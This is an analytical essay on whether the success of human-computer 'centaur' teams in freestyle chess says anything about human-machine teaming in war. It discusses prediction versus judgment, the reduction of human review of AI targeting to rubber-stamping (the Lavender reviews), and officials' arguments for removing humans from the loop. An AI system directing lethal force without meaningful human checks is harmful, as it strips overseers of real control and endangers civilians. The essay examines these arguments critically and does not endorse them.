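In the first chapter of *On War* (1832), Clausewitz wrote that of all human activities, war is most like a game of cards. He was thinking of chance. Good and bad luck run through war from the beginning, so exact calculation never has a firm basis. A card player bets without seeing the other hands and can lose on a good bet, whereas almost the only luck in chess is in who gets the white pieces.

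War is more uncertain than a card game. A pack has a known number of cards, so a player can work out the odds of drawing an ace. Lindsay separates this kind of risk from the deeper uncertainty of combat, in which people do not always know which variables matter, let alone how likely each value is. Programs have also beaten professionals at poker, so hidden cards alone do not stop machines from playing well. Clausewitz's remark is a weak argument against comparing war with games, because he was making such a comparison himself.

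Clausewitz's account of friction sets war apart from both cards and chess. He describes a traveller who decides, late in the day, to cover two more stages before dark, which should take four or five hours on a good road with fresh horses. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, and by night the traveller is glad to find any lodging. An army consists of many people, each of whom can be late, tired or mistaken, and their small failures add up until "one always falls short of the intended goal".

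Once a freestyle chess team had entered a move, the piece went where the team had sent it, whereas a military unit can get lost on the way. Freestyle chess did have some friction away from the board, as the Hydra team found when it installed its larger machine two days before the start.

A chess opponent fights back, as a military enemy does, and Kosyrev did so well enough to beat Dieb Fritz. People often cite the enemy's reactions as a difference between war and chess. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes Clausewitz's line that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts", and concludes that nobody can predict the outcome. Clausewitz was contrasting war with crafts and the fine arts, not with games. War differs from chess in how many reactions are open to the enemy, because war has no list of legal moves.

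### Prediction and judgment

The differences alone don't show whether they hurt the machine more than the person. Lindsay and the economist Goldfarb have the most developed answer. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier but has left judgment to people. In Lindsay's example, a weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

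For a military example, suppose an image-recognition system reports an 85 percent probability that a lorry is a missile launcher and a 15 percent probability that it is a civilian vehicle. That is the prediction. The commander still has to decide how good it would be to destroy a launcher (V) and how bad it would be to hit civilians (C). If holding fire counts as zero and p is the probability of a launcher, firing is worthwhile when

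p × V > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (V + C).

Suppose the prediction is 85 percent. A commander who thinks hitting civilians is nine times as bad as destroying the launcher is good needs a probability above 90 percent, and so holds fire. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded port, destroying it becomes far more valuable. If hitting civilians is now only twice as bad as destroying the launcher is good, the threshold drops to about 67 percent and the commander fires on the same prediction.

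When situations are similar enough, the commander can make this judgment once and order the system to fire above a set threshold. When they differ too much for one rule, somebody has to judge each case. The prediction itself can also be wrong. If a system was trained only on launchers in deserts, its estimate of 85 percent may be worthless over a snowy forest, because the conditions of use differ from those of training. This problem is called distribution shift.

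Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well where data are good and judgment is clear. They sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teams (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

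A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), argues that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgment that AI needs.

Chess belongs in the top left cell, with logistics. Its data are plentiful and nobody disputes the goal, so by this scheme a machine should need no partner. Yet human partners helped in 2005, because the engines still predicted badly in some positions and Cramton and Stephen improved the predictions. They didn't have to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect soldiers to contribute mainly judgment. The tournament therefore gives little support to Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for people in war, but it doesn't count against it either.

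### Lindsay's argument from institutions

In a 2023 article, Lindsay explains why good data and clear judgment should be scarce in war. He argues that AI has succeeded in commerce because of institutions, the rules and arrangements that allow people to cooperate. Technical standards make data comparable, contracts settle who may use the data, and firms can roughly predict what their customers and partners will do. War tends to break out where institutions are weak, so the conditions that favour fighting are also those in which AI works worst.

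He checks this against eight conditions for successful machine learning that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up. Only one, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. But this tolerance does not extend to a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

Some of the conditions go beyond the comparison with chess. Machine learning suits tasks in which nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision, but commanders question their staff and may have to explain their own decisions to a court martial. It also suits tasks that change slowly, a condition that AI will undermine if it speeds up war, as its promoters expect. The list is partly out of date, because language models have become much better at the long chains of common-sense reasoning that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought unsuited to machine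 learning.

By this measure, freestyle chess was about as institutionalised as a contest can be. The Playchess server enforced the rules, kept time and recorded the result, and all the players had agreed to this.

Lindsay concludes that many stories about robots winning decisive set-piece battles, including "centaur" versions, rest on a "political fantasy". He objects more to the tidy battles in these stories than to human-machine teams, which he describes in the same article as the most realistic form of military automation. He thinks armed conflict is more likely to break out where armies cannot use AI effectively. He also sees a long-term shift from open war between states towards subversion and other limited struggles, though he allows that the war in Ukraine, Europe's largest land war since 1945, may be an exception.

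He also concedes that no war is completely without rules. Geography, doctrine and shared practices constrain both sides, and armed drones and automated sensors already work where their tasks are stable enough. He sees more promise in logistics, medicine and personnel work, the parts of military life that most resemble peace. If tasks vary in how well they suit automation, some military tasks are closer to chess than others, and the general claim that war is unlike chess is little help in judging any one of them.

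### Orientation and abduction

Johnson bases his case on John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Johnson thinks orienting is the most important step, and that people often miss this by reading the loop as advice to get through it faster than the enemy, which would favour machines. Orientation is the picture of the world through which people interpret what they see, which they build from their culture, past experience and new information. It also affects what they look for, so better sensors and faster processors do not help much if the picture is wrong. He argues that machines lack the human understanding needed to make sense of a new strategic situation.

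Goldfarb and Lindsay's account conflicts with Johnson's because they equate orientation with prediction, the part of a decision that machines are taking over. Johnson also expects that a machine's prediction and a person's judgment will be hard to separate in practice. In the lorry example, a commander who reads "missile launcher, 85 percent" may never ask what else the vehicle could be. Johnson therefore doubts that armed forces can contain the effects of AI by restricting it to tactical decisions.

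He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them, which leaves little room for the strategic centaurs that Barry and his colleagues want. But he accepts that Boyd's loop is a helpful analogy and not a tested model, so anyone who rejects the chess comparison for lack of evidence should be equally cautious about the loop.

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that decisions in war require abduction, whereas machine learning relies on induction. Induction infers a general rule from many observed cases, while abduction infers the explanation that would best account for a puzzling set of facts. Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

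If an enemy's radios fall silent, and silence came before a retreat in eight of ten earlier cases, induction suggests a retreat. An officer who also notices fuel moving towards the front may think of another explanation, that the enemy is hiding preparations for an attack. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about what can happen when no one looks for another explanation. Officials fed their data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win, and it answered that they had won in 1965.

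The engines of 2005 worked largely by deduction, calculating what followed from the rules. Without a complete set of rules, a military system can deduce much less and has to rely on past cases, and Hunter and Bowen are right that this is a weaker position. It is less clear that machines are limited to past cases while people are not. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is a standard example of abduction, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think an AI could do it accurately for some illnesses. People also miss the right explanation, as the US Navy did with Japanese torpedoes in Work's own example.

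### Two conclusions that people run together

Critics of the analogy tend to move between the claim that the chess result is no evidence about war and the separate claim that people matter more in war than in chess. This is easy to do because both claims count against replacing soldiers with machines.

If war is too unlike chess for the 2005 result to count, the result is not evidence either way on whether teams beat machines in war. An argument that people matter more in war needs evidence of how well they perform in the conditions that defeat machines. Most of the differences from chess hurt people too. An officer with bad reports makes bad guesses, and generals have few wars to learn from.

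Other writers start from the same differences but reach the opposite conclusion. The US Army Research Laboratory warned in a report on its fiscal year 2020 work that the speed and complexity of operations against a strong enemy "may often exceed human cognitive ability". It took machine victories at the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II as a sign that AI might help with command. An article in War on the Rocks went further, arguing that because war is becoming faster and more complex, advanced AI "should shape command decisions" at the higher levels, even though its most decisive recommendations often defy human understanding.

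Goldfarb and Lindsay do conclude that people will matter more, but their argument is about demand. Just as a fall in the price of bread makes people want more butter, easier access to prediction makes organisations want more judgment. That doesn't mean they will get it, or that it will be good. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves write that "judgment is hard", and they expect even a junior soldier to be both a "Clausewitzian genius" and "a talented hacker", which is a high standard. They also expect enemies to attack judgment through disinformation and by dividing allies and societies, so people could matter more in war because they are a weakness for enemies to exploit.

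A little arithmetic shows what evidence is missing. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that a person corrects, and w the share of the right decisions that the person wrongly overrules. If every decision matters equally, the person improves the result only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w, which is the same as c / w > (1 − e) / e.

If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, a person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a bad decision as a good one to improve on the machine's decisions. If it is wrong 40 percent of the time, the person must be more than one and a half times as likely. This is a reason to think that people might matter more in war, because a worse machine is easier to improve on.

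But an officer in a confusing battle may not meet even the lower standard of correcting more of the machine's decisions than they spoil. If the machine gets 60 of 100 decisions right, an officer who corrects 12 of the bad ones and spoils 15 of the good ones lowers the total to 57. Planners can't learn how common such officers are by comparing chess with war. They need trials in which people, machines and teams all do the same military task.

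### Which features have to match

Defenders of the analogy can reply that no analogy matches in every respect. Engineers test model aircraft in wind tunnels even though the models carry no passengers, because they want to study the airflow. The differences between chess and war, however many, undermine the analogy only if some of them affect the point at issue.

Some military researchers find chess useful on these terms. Doug Lange, who manages machine-learning research at a US Navy laboratory, told DVIDS, a US military news service, that chess is simple compared with warfare, but that with enough changes the game "starts to look like a command and control problem". DARPA deliberately alluded to chess when it named one of its planning projects SCEPTER, in which one E stands for "Engine". The project's manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense that there was a lot to learn from chess engines,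 which can advise human players as well as beat them.

This reply defeats the claim that chess can never be evidence about war, but defenders who use it must also say which features matter. The size of the board is irrelevant to the claim that a team beats a machine alone. In 2005 it mattered that Cramton and Stephen could find the engines' mistakes, usually had time to look for them, and had learned from practice where to look. It also mattered that everyone agreed on what a mistake was. Full visibility, alternate turns and easy practice were important because they made these things possible.

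Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, also compare games with military command feature by feature. They describe each problem by ten characteristics, including the availability of data, the clarity of goals, incomplete information and how soon past experience goes out of date. They ask for specific values, such as "once every few days" for the tempo of an operation rather than just "high" or "low". They apply the scheme to chess and to command tasks such as managing sensors, and recommend assessing AI systems against the needs of each command process. But the ten characteristics describe only the problem, so a planner interested in centaurs would have to add whether a person can catch the machine's mistakes.

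The answer can be very different for Work's imagined commander, who adjusts each missile salvo with a machine's advice, than for a government deciding whether to go to war.

| What the human partner needs | Freestyle chess, 2005 | Adjusting a missile salvo | Deciding whether to go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent check on the machine | Other engines, and the visible board | Little beyond the scout missile's report | Several agencies and advisers |
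| Time to use it | Usually | The pause between salvos | Often days or weeks |
| Quick, clear results to learn from | Thousands of games | The effect of the next salvo, if anyone can see it | Almost none |
| An agreed idea of a mistake | Yes | Mostly | Often not |

The missile salvo is much closer to chess than the decision to go to war is, although the War College paper would use its centaurs for the higher-level decision. In the salvo, the commander can't easily check the machine independently, because both depend on what one missile reports. If that report is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. Cramton and Stephen avoided a similar problem by comparing two chess programs, Shredder and Fritz. A second scout missile with a different kind of sensor might help the commander more than a better program would.

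## The view that chess foretells the end of the human partner

Whether a commander can catch a machine's mistakes also depends on how many the machine still makes. In chess, machines kept making fewer mistakes after 2005, and a third group of writers thinks Work left this out. They accept the comparison between chess and war, but they think the human-machine team was a temporary stage in chess and expect it to be one in war too.

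### Three stages

At first people play better than machines, as Kasparov did when he beat 32 computers in Hamburg. Then machines become good enough to help, and a person and a machine together beat either one alone. Finally the machine becomes so good that a human partner can only make its play worse, and chess engines have now reached this stage.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made this argument in a Reddit comment about Tyler Cowen, whose book had given Work the analogy. *Gwern about centaurs*, a post by avturchin on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the comment. Gwern thought it obvious that engines would keep improving until the centaur became "a net liability", and he said the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes a February 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that put it at 15 or 20 years. Neither man was discussing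 war, though Amodei did expect the same phase to be much shorter in software engineering.

The sequence can occur even if people get no worse. An officer might correct 60 percent of a machine's bad decisions and wrongly overrule 5 percent of its good ones. If the machine gets 80 of 100 decisions right, the officer corrects 12, spoils 4 and raises the total to 88. If a later version gets 95 right, the same officer corrects 3, spoils almost 5 and lowers the total from 95 to about 93. An officer who noticed this could stop interfering, and the team would then do as well as the machine, but the officer would add nothing and might slow the team down.

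For machines to make the human partner unnecessary in war, they have to keep improving at military tasks, and faster than the people who check them. Chess engines improved at a game that stayed the same. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* objects that futurists tend to imagine future weapons in present-day wars, when the political context of war may also change. If it does, a machine could outperform people at a kind of fighting that no longer matters much.

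Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the Army War College, think such changes hurt people at least as much. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first of three linked articles, they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War rarely offers any of them, and officers who make bad calls may not live to learn from them. Hill and Gerras also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical methods matched or beat clinicians' judgment. This is a good argument against assuming that people have a lasting advantage, but a weaker one for machines. Hill and Gerras point out that a machine can survive its mistakes, but it also needs feedback to recognize and learn from them.

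The sequence also depends on the machine being able to do the whole job. A chess engine needs a person only to move the pieces, whereas an army needs people to carry ammunition and hold ground. Chess is only one example, so it shows that the sequence is possible but not that it always happens. The investor's newsletter *Nothing to Check* says chess is the only field whose centaur era has already run its full course, and argues that the length of such an era depends on the field.

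### Chess after Work's speeches

*What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (Lohn, 2020), published in War on the Rocks that January, described what had happened to chess since Work made the analogy famous. Lohn, then a scientist at the RAND Corporation, was answering a call for ideas from a national commission on AI co-chaired by Work and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He accepted that computers alone now played the best chess, and he expected AI to enter combat first as an aid to training and to catching mistakes, then as a real teammate. If AI became superhuman even in narrow areas, he thought it could steer combat in directions that neither people nor machines could predict.

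Yet he concluded that chess suggests AI will not replace soldiers, because people remained the focus of the chess world. When he walked past the world computer championship in Stockholm, three people were watching, while millions followed the human championship online. This is a weak reason, because chess has human champions largely for its audience, and an army that could win without soldiers would have no such reason to keep them.

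Lohn's account of how engines changed human play is more useful. In the second game of the 2018 world championship, the challenger, Fabiano Caruana, played a rare tenth move that he had found with computer help. The move may have been weaker than the usual ones, but it shook the champion, Magnus Carlsen, who realised that he was facing Caruana's computer analysis as well as Caruana. Seven moves later Carlsen passed up a promising attack because he suspected that Caruana was still playing prepared moves. Lohn imagines American officers in Carlsen's position after an enemy has jammed their link to their own computers. Every odd enemy move might look like the work of a superior machine, and the officers might respond with extreme caution or with something deliberately strange.

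That possibility complicates the third stage. An army might want officers who can decide without a machine, even if the machine is better, because the enemy can cut off access to it. Freestyle chess players did not face this risk because they were not allowed to cut off an opponent's computer.

### Machine heads and human bodies

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), a reply to Scharre in the Army War College's quarterly, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to take over the decisions while people keep the physical work. They call such teams minotaurs, after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body. Freestyle chess had a similar team in 2005, when Eros Riccio's father entered whatever moves the chess program Shredder suggested and won.

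Sparrow and Henschke argue that in many jobs it will be easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the person who carries them out. The founders of AI expected reasoning to be the hard part, but seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder. Computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking, but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Research on AI is also moving faster than research on robots. Sparrow and Henschke think military writers missed this because most successful military robots were aircraft, which don't have to cross mud, stairs or rubble, or pick anything up.

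Civilian work already has this shape. In Amazon's warehouses, software stores goods wherever it will save time, so workers could not even find a product without the handheld device that tells them where to go. Long-haul drivers follow routes that an algorithm chooses while sensors report on their driving. Sparrow and Henschke expect a similar division of labour in several kinds of military work:

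| Setting | What the machine decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Stores and logistics | What to send, where and how | Collect, pack and load |
| Artillery | Which targets to hit and in what order, perhaps when to fire | Move, position and load the guns |
| Warships | Routes, air defence, priority of targets | Load weapons, maintain them and service the engines |
| Infantry | What counts as a threat, what the squad should aim for | Cross difficult ground and clear buildings |

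The argument about infantry depends on a machine's advice turning into command. In 2022 the US Army, which was developing a mixed-reality headset, sent industry a request that listed target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant" among the AI features it might want. The machine would nominally only advise, but soldiers who know that it combines reports from many sensors will hesitate to contradict it. Once it is good enough, contradicting it puts the rest of the squad at risk, and its advice eventually becomes an order in effect. Soldiers would then spend most of their time pursuing goals that a machine had set.

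The inference from warehouses to battlefields is less secure. Amazon controls its shelves, and no one is hiding the products or jamming the handheld devices. Sparrow and Henschke partly answer this objection by pointing out that some targeting decisions are simple, since every tank or submarine in a given area may be a legitimate target. Their answer doesn't cover an infantry squad that has to judge whether the people it meets in a building are legitimate targets.

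They are more cautious about an AI general. AI does well at wargames because it can play them over and over. They think machines would already outperform people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen, but simulations do not yet represent weapons, terrain and populations accurately. They expect that if simulations improve enough, victory may come to depend on which side has the better AI.

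Some advocates of keeping centaurs accept the imbalance. Barry and Wilcox's *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute in 2025, cites the military analyst Jack Watling's view that autonomous systems are unlikely to match infantry manoeuvre in difficult terrain in the foreseeable future. The article also describes generative AI already taking over knowledge work in higher headquarters. On this evidence, a staff officer is easier to replace than a rifleman, the reverse of what many officers probably expect.

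Part of the dispute with Scharre is about what counts as a single team. Sparrow and Henschke concede that although a squad under an AI leader is a minotaur, the same squad and the human officer above that leader may together form a centaur. The humans in Scharre's account, who command at the level of the mission, could therefore coexist with minotaurs at lower levels of command.

The two sides also disagree about how to classify C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement so that the gun does not hit friendly aircraft. Scharre treats it as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to refuse authorisation. But an operator who refuses once in a thousand engagements may still be worth having if that refusal stops the gun from firing on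 a friendly helicopter.

### The chocolate factory

A different argument for the end of the human partner concerns pace. Hill and Gerras (2024) make it in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second article of their series, published in War Room on 12 September 2024. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that all is well and has the belt run even faster.

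Hill and Gerras accept, for the sake of argument, that people have abilities that machines lack. They argue that a human-machine team still won't necessarily perform better, because the system may leave people no chance to use those abilities.

More sensors, more autonomous weapons and denser networks produce more decisions at a faster pace, and people fall behind. Each late decision makes the next one more out of date, so the people responsible look for shortcuts. They may approve many of the machine's recommendations at once and lose track of what they have approved. They may accept whatever the machine recommends. Or they may change its settings without permission, for instance by marking urgent decisions as routine, asking for less information or letting the machine handle more cases alone. In a tightly connected system, any of these shortcuts can cause trouble far from the person who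 took it.

Their evidence for the shortcuts comes mainly from Lavender and its 20-second reviews. One officer who used the system said that the targets never end and that another 36,000 were waiting. A second officer said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

These figures point to two separate problems, the number of cases and the time available for each decision. At 20 seconds each, one analyst would clear 36,000 cases in 200 hours. At ten minutes each, the same work would take one analyst 6,000 hours, but 100 analysts could finish it in 60. An army can therefore shorten a queue by assigning more people or by having the machine produce fewer targets. More people would not help with a decision that has to be made within two seconds, because they would not make any one person think faster.

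Lavender's users faced such a queue and dealt with the flood of recommendations by spending 20 seconds on each. Their commanders could have slowed the flow, as Lucy's supervisor could have slowed the belt. Hill and Gerras's argument is stronger where the enemy sets the pace. They limit their claim to high-intensity war and allow that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings. They identify a way for teams to fail but do not measure how often it happens, and they offer no trial in which a machine alone beats a team at a military task.

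### Law and responsibility

Who ought to decide does not depend only on who would perform better. Many countries let juries decide criminal cases without first proving that jurors are more accurate than a statistical model. A government can likewise require a person to decide whom to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, stated American policy in those terms in 2023, as quoted by Hill and Gerras: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop."

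In the last article of the series, Hill and Gerras reply that "we should not do it" is a different claim from "we cannot do it". They write that moral objections have a dismal record of preventing new weapons, and that arms control does better once both sides have the technology. The distinction is sound, and it also means that an army's ability to hand over a decision is no reason to do so. But the legal reply does not support Work's claim that human-machine teams would win. Someone who defends human decisions as a duty has to accept that an army may lose battles by fulfilling it.

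Sparrow and Henschke take that drawback seriously. If minotaurs win battles and lose fewer soldiers, commanders have a moral reason to use them, because they owe their troops protection from needless risk. They weigh this against Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, and against a republican tradition that objects to arbitrary power. A machine cannot respect a soldier or take part in giving reasons. But they find both objections awkward to state, because human generals also send people to their deaths for larger purposes, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting machines do it. They add that if it is wrong for a machine to give people orders, it is hard to see how it could be right for a machine to kill them.

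People who hold this view expect the law to assign blame to a human further up the chain of command. That would give bereaved parents a name, but it would be fair only if the named officer could have known what the machine was about to do and stopped it. An analyst with 20 seconds could hardly have done either. For the legal answer to be fair, the person in the loop must have enough time and information to refuse.

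Some defenders add that people are more humane than machines. Hill and Gerras doubt this, citing research by Shane Schweitzer and colleagues in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. The research concerned hiring rather than combat, but it suggests that a person who works from a machine's list may not bring much compassion to the task. Soldiers also make mistakes without machines. Ramos (2026) draws on his service in a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, yet his title is *We Shot the Wrong People*. The duty to keep a person responsible does not depend on that person being right more often than a machine.

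### Officers and officials in 2025 and 2026

Officials now say openly that people may be too slow, though few of them mention chess. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He allowed for human supervision but not intervention. The Modern War Institute's January 2025 article *Strategic Centaurs* expects minotaurs at the lower levels for a similar reason: human involvement in tactical decisions will come to look like a limiting factor.

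James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the most sweeping statement of this view. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he predicts that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even "on the loop" as supervisors who can step in, will lose. He pictures thousands of drone swarms under AI agents that fight and reprogram themselves faster than any staff could follow. People would still decide whether to start a war. Their last order would be the "commander's intent", a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages, written before the war began, that tells the machines what to achieve and what never to do.

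Lacey's scenario depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He says a delay would make little difference, because AI built only for war would be enough. But he admits that such systems may break down in situations outside their training, which is a reason to keep the supervisors he wants to remove. The commander's intent has a similar problem, because its writers would have to foresee the decisions of a whole war, including the moral ones.

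He also reports that an AI-assisted targeting system made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes, and a large staff could still divide that work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, maintains that people always make the final decision on whether and when to fire, according to Webtekno's *Eski CIA Başkanından Çarpıcı Öngörü*. His claim is consistent with these numbers, but they don't show how carefully anyone looked at each target.

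TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that in October 2026 David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, predicted that armies would have "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems" by 2030. Webtekno adds that he expects AI staff officers to direct groups of machines as large as a battalion, with little or no human intervention. The machines he predicts would mostly command other machines, so they resemble an engine playing alone more than a minotaur.

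Others accept the premise about speed without drawing the conclusion. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 16 September 2026 that advantage would go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first, but he did not say that people should stop deciding, according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington the same day feared the speed would leave people unable to check the targets in time.

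A narrower version of the view is easier to defend. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a person who makes each decision limits the speed of the whole system, but that this matters only for certain decisions. Its main example is cyber defence. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026, so defenders now have hours to respond instead of months. For planning, intelligence and logistics, the article says people should keep making the decisions.

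### How long the stage might last

Even if the sequence repeats in war, Work's doctrine could still be right for as long as teams of people and machines are ahead. An offset strategy is meant to provide only a temporary lead. American reliance on nuclear weapons offset Soviet numbers for about 20 years, and guided weapons kept their advantage for about 40. By that standard, a 20-year lead for the teams would be respectable.

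No one knows how much of the period remains. A ten-year period that began with Work's speeches in 2015 would already be over, and a 20-year one would end in 2035. But nothing happened in war in 2015 to mark the start of such a period, and the timing will differ from task to task. Missile defence may be close to the point where a person only gets in the way, while no machine has yet shown that it can decide when to end a war. *Strategic Centaurs* defends human control, yet it looks only a fairly short way ahead, calling the centaur unavoidable "in the near term" and critical within the next ten years. A decade is long enough to justify training officers for the role, but armed forces keep their aircraft and habits of command for much longer.

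The timing also affects which country gains. Work expected authoritarian regimes to choose full automation and lose to American human-machine teams. Hill and Gerras also expect that choice, citing shrinking populations, fear of coups and fear of the United States. A US Army report quoted in Warrior Maven's *China Copies US Manned-Unmanned Teaming With Different Twist* adds that China's leaders worry about corruption in the lower ranks and would like machine guidance to replace the individual soldier's decisions. If machines alone overtake teams, these regimes will have made the right choice for reasons unrelated to performance, and the side with the better teams will have the most to unlearn.

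An army may also find it hard to tell when the stage has ended. Chess players could look at results from thousands of games. Hill and Gerras want armies to put AI through rigorous tests against the best human experts, which is the nearest military equivalent. But they would accept that AI cannot win such tests only after good-faith efforts that would probably last decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. On that timetable, their prediction could be wrong for the whole career of an officer who begins training with a machine today.

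## What the tournaments showed and how the human contribution shrank

Chess players found out much sooner than an army could how long human help would remain useful. The PAL/CSS series ran to eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and researchers have since analysed many of the games. Work mentioned only the first tournament, although the last had taken place seven years before he spoke. The later tournaments support a weaker version of his claim.

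### Work's claims against the record

In 2015 Work told an audience that two amateurs with three personal computers had won $20,000 against "a field of supercomputers" and grandmasters, according to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015). He was right about the amateurs and their computers, but $20,000 was roughly the whole prize fund. ChessBase lists $10,000 for the winner and says the other seven quarter-finalists shared the rest, some of it in software. The "field of supercomputers" was one program, Hydra, which its owners entered twice.

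Work was wrong to claim in April 2015 that a person and a machine together "always" beat a machine, even for the tournament he had in mind. Dieb Fritz played with no human operator and finished sixth of 43 in the main event, ahead of many entries with human help. Kosyrev then knocked it out.

The 70 percent figure that Defense News reported in September is harder to check because nobody has traced it to a source. Neither of the two large statistical studies of freestyle games gives it. A table of freestyle ratings from July 2007 shows exactly 70 percent for Vvarkey, but that is one successful entrant's score in 15 games against all kinds of opponents, not a measure of how often teams beat engines.

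Like Work, Jason Matheny, then director of the agency that funds research for US intelligence, overstated the result. Route Fifty also quotes him on the "popular theory" that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer can beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer. The 2005 tournament could not have shown that. In the knock-out rounds, including the final, Cramton and Stephen beat only other human-machine teams. The only knock-out match between a team and an unassisted engine was Kosyrev's against Dieb Fritz, and Kosyrev was a grandmaster.

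### The tournaments after 2005

The later events give a better idea of how much the human partners added, because many more engines entered alone. For four of the eight tournaments, ChessBase's reports show how many of them reached the final stage:

| Final stage | Time per player | Unassisted engines that qualified | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 60 minutes + 15 seconds a move | 1 of 8 | ZackS |
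| April 2006 | 45 minutes + 5 seconds a move | 4 of 8 | Zor_champ, with Hydra |
| July 2006 | 60 minutes + 15 seconds a move | 0 of 8 | Rajlich's team, with Rybka |
| June 2007 | 60 minutes + 15 seconds a move | 5 of 10 | Rajlich's team, with Rybka |

Hydra won the second tournament under the name Zor_champ, which it had also used in 2005 when it came 24th without human help. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the series, calls Zor_champ a team in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, but he does not report how much its human members intervened. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently took first place in the series, which is true of this event only if Zor_champ counts as a centaur.

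Second and third place are more informative. Vasik Rajlich, an international master, came second with Rybka, an engine he had written, and Rybka playing alone came third. This is about as close as the series came to testing the same program with and without a human partner. Rajlich knew the program better than anyone, and together they finished one place above Rybka alone. However, this was one tournament, and the two entries may not have had equal hardware.

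The organisers concluded that the clock had been too fast for people. They went back to 60 minutes and 15 seconds for the third tournament so that the human partners could play "a more constructive role". About 30 engines entered alone, most of them versions of Rybka, and none reached the final. If eight finalists were drawn at random from 100 entrants, 30 of them engines, there would be only about a 1 in 20 chance of drawing no engines, so human help probably made a difference. But three of the engines reached the tie-breaks, and Nickel thought a different outcome had been equally possible.

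He also found that extra people did not always help. His own two-man team lost in the tie-breaks, which he blamed on the lack of a strict division of tasks. The Indian grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran, rated 2692, won only two games before dropping out.

A year later, at the same speed, the engines did much better. About half of the 112 entrants in the sixth tournament let their engines play automatically, and Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, counted five unassisted engines among the ten qualifiers. Since unassisted engines made up about half of both the entrants and the qualifiers, the results give no evidence that a human partner helped. No grandmaster qualified. ZackS, the 2005 winner, came 54th with 4 points out of 8.

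Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, took first place with five wins and three draws. It had no human help during its games, though a person had done a good deal to prepare it. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, had entered the previous tournament under another name with similar hardware. He came second last in that final after program errors, lost connections and a bad move in the engine's opening book, the file of prepared moves that it plays without calculating. He attributed the improvement to better preparation, fewer errors and some luck.

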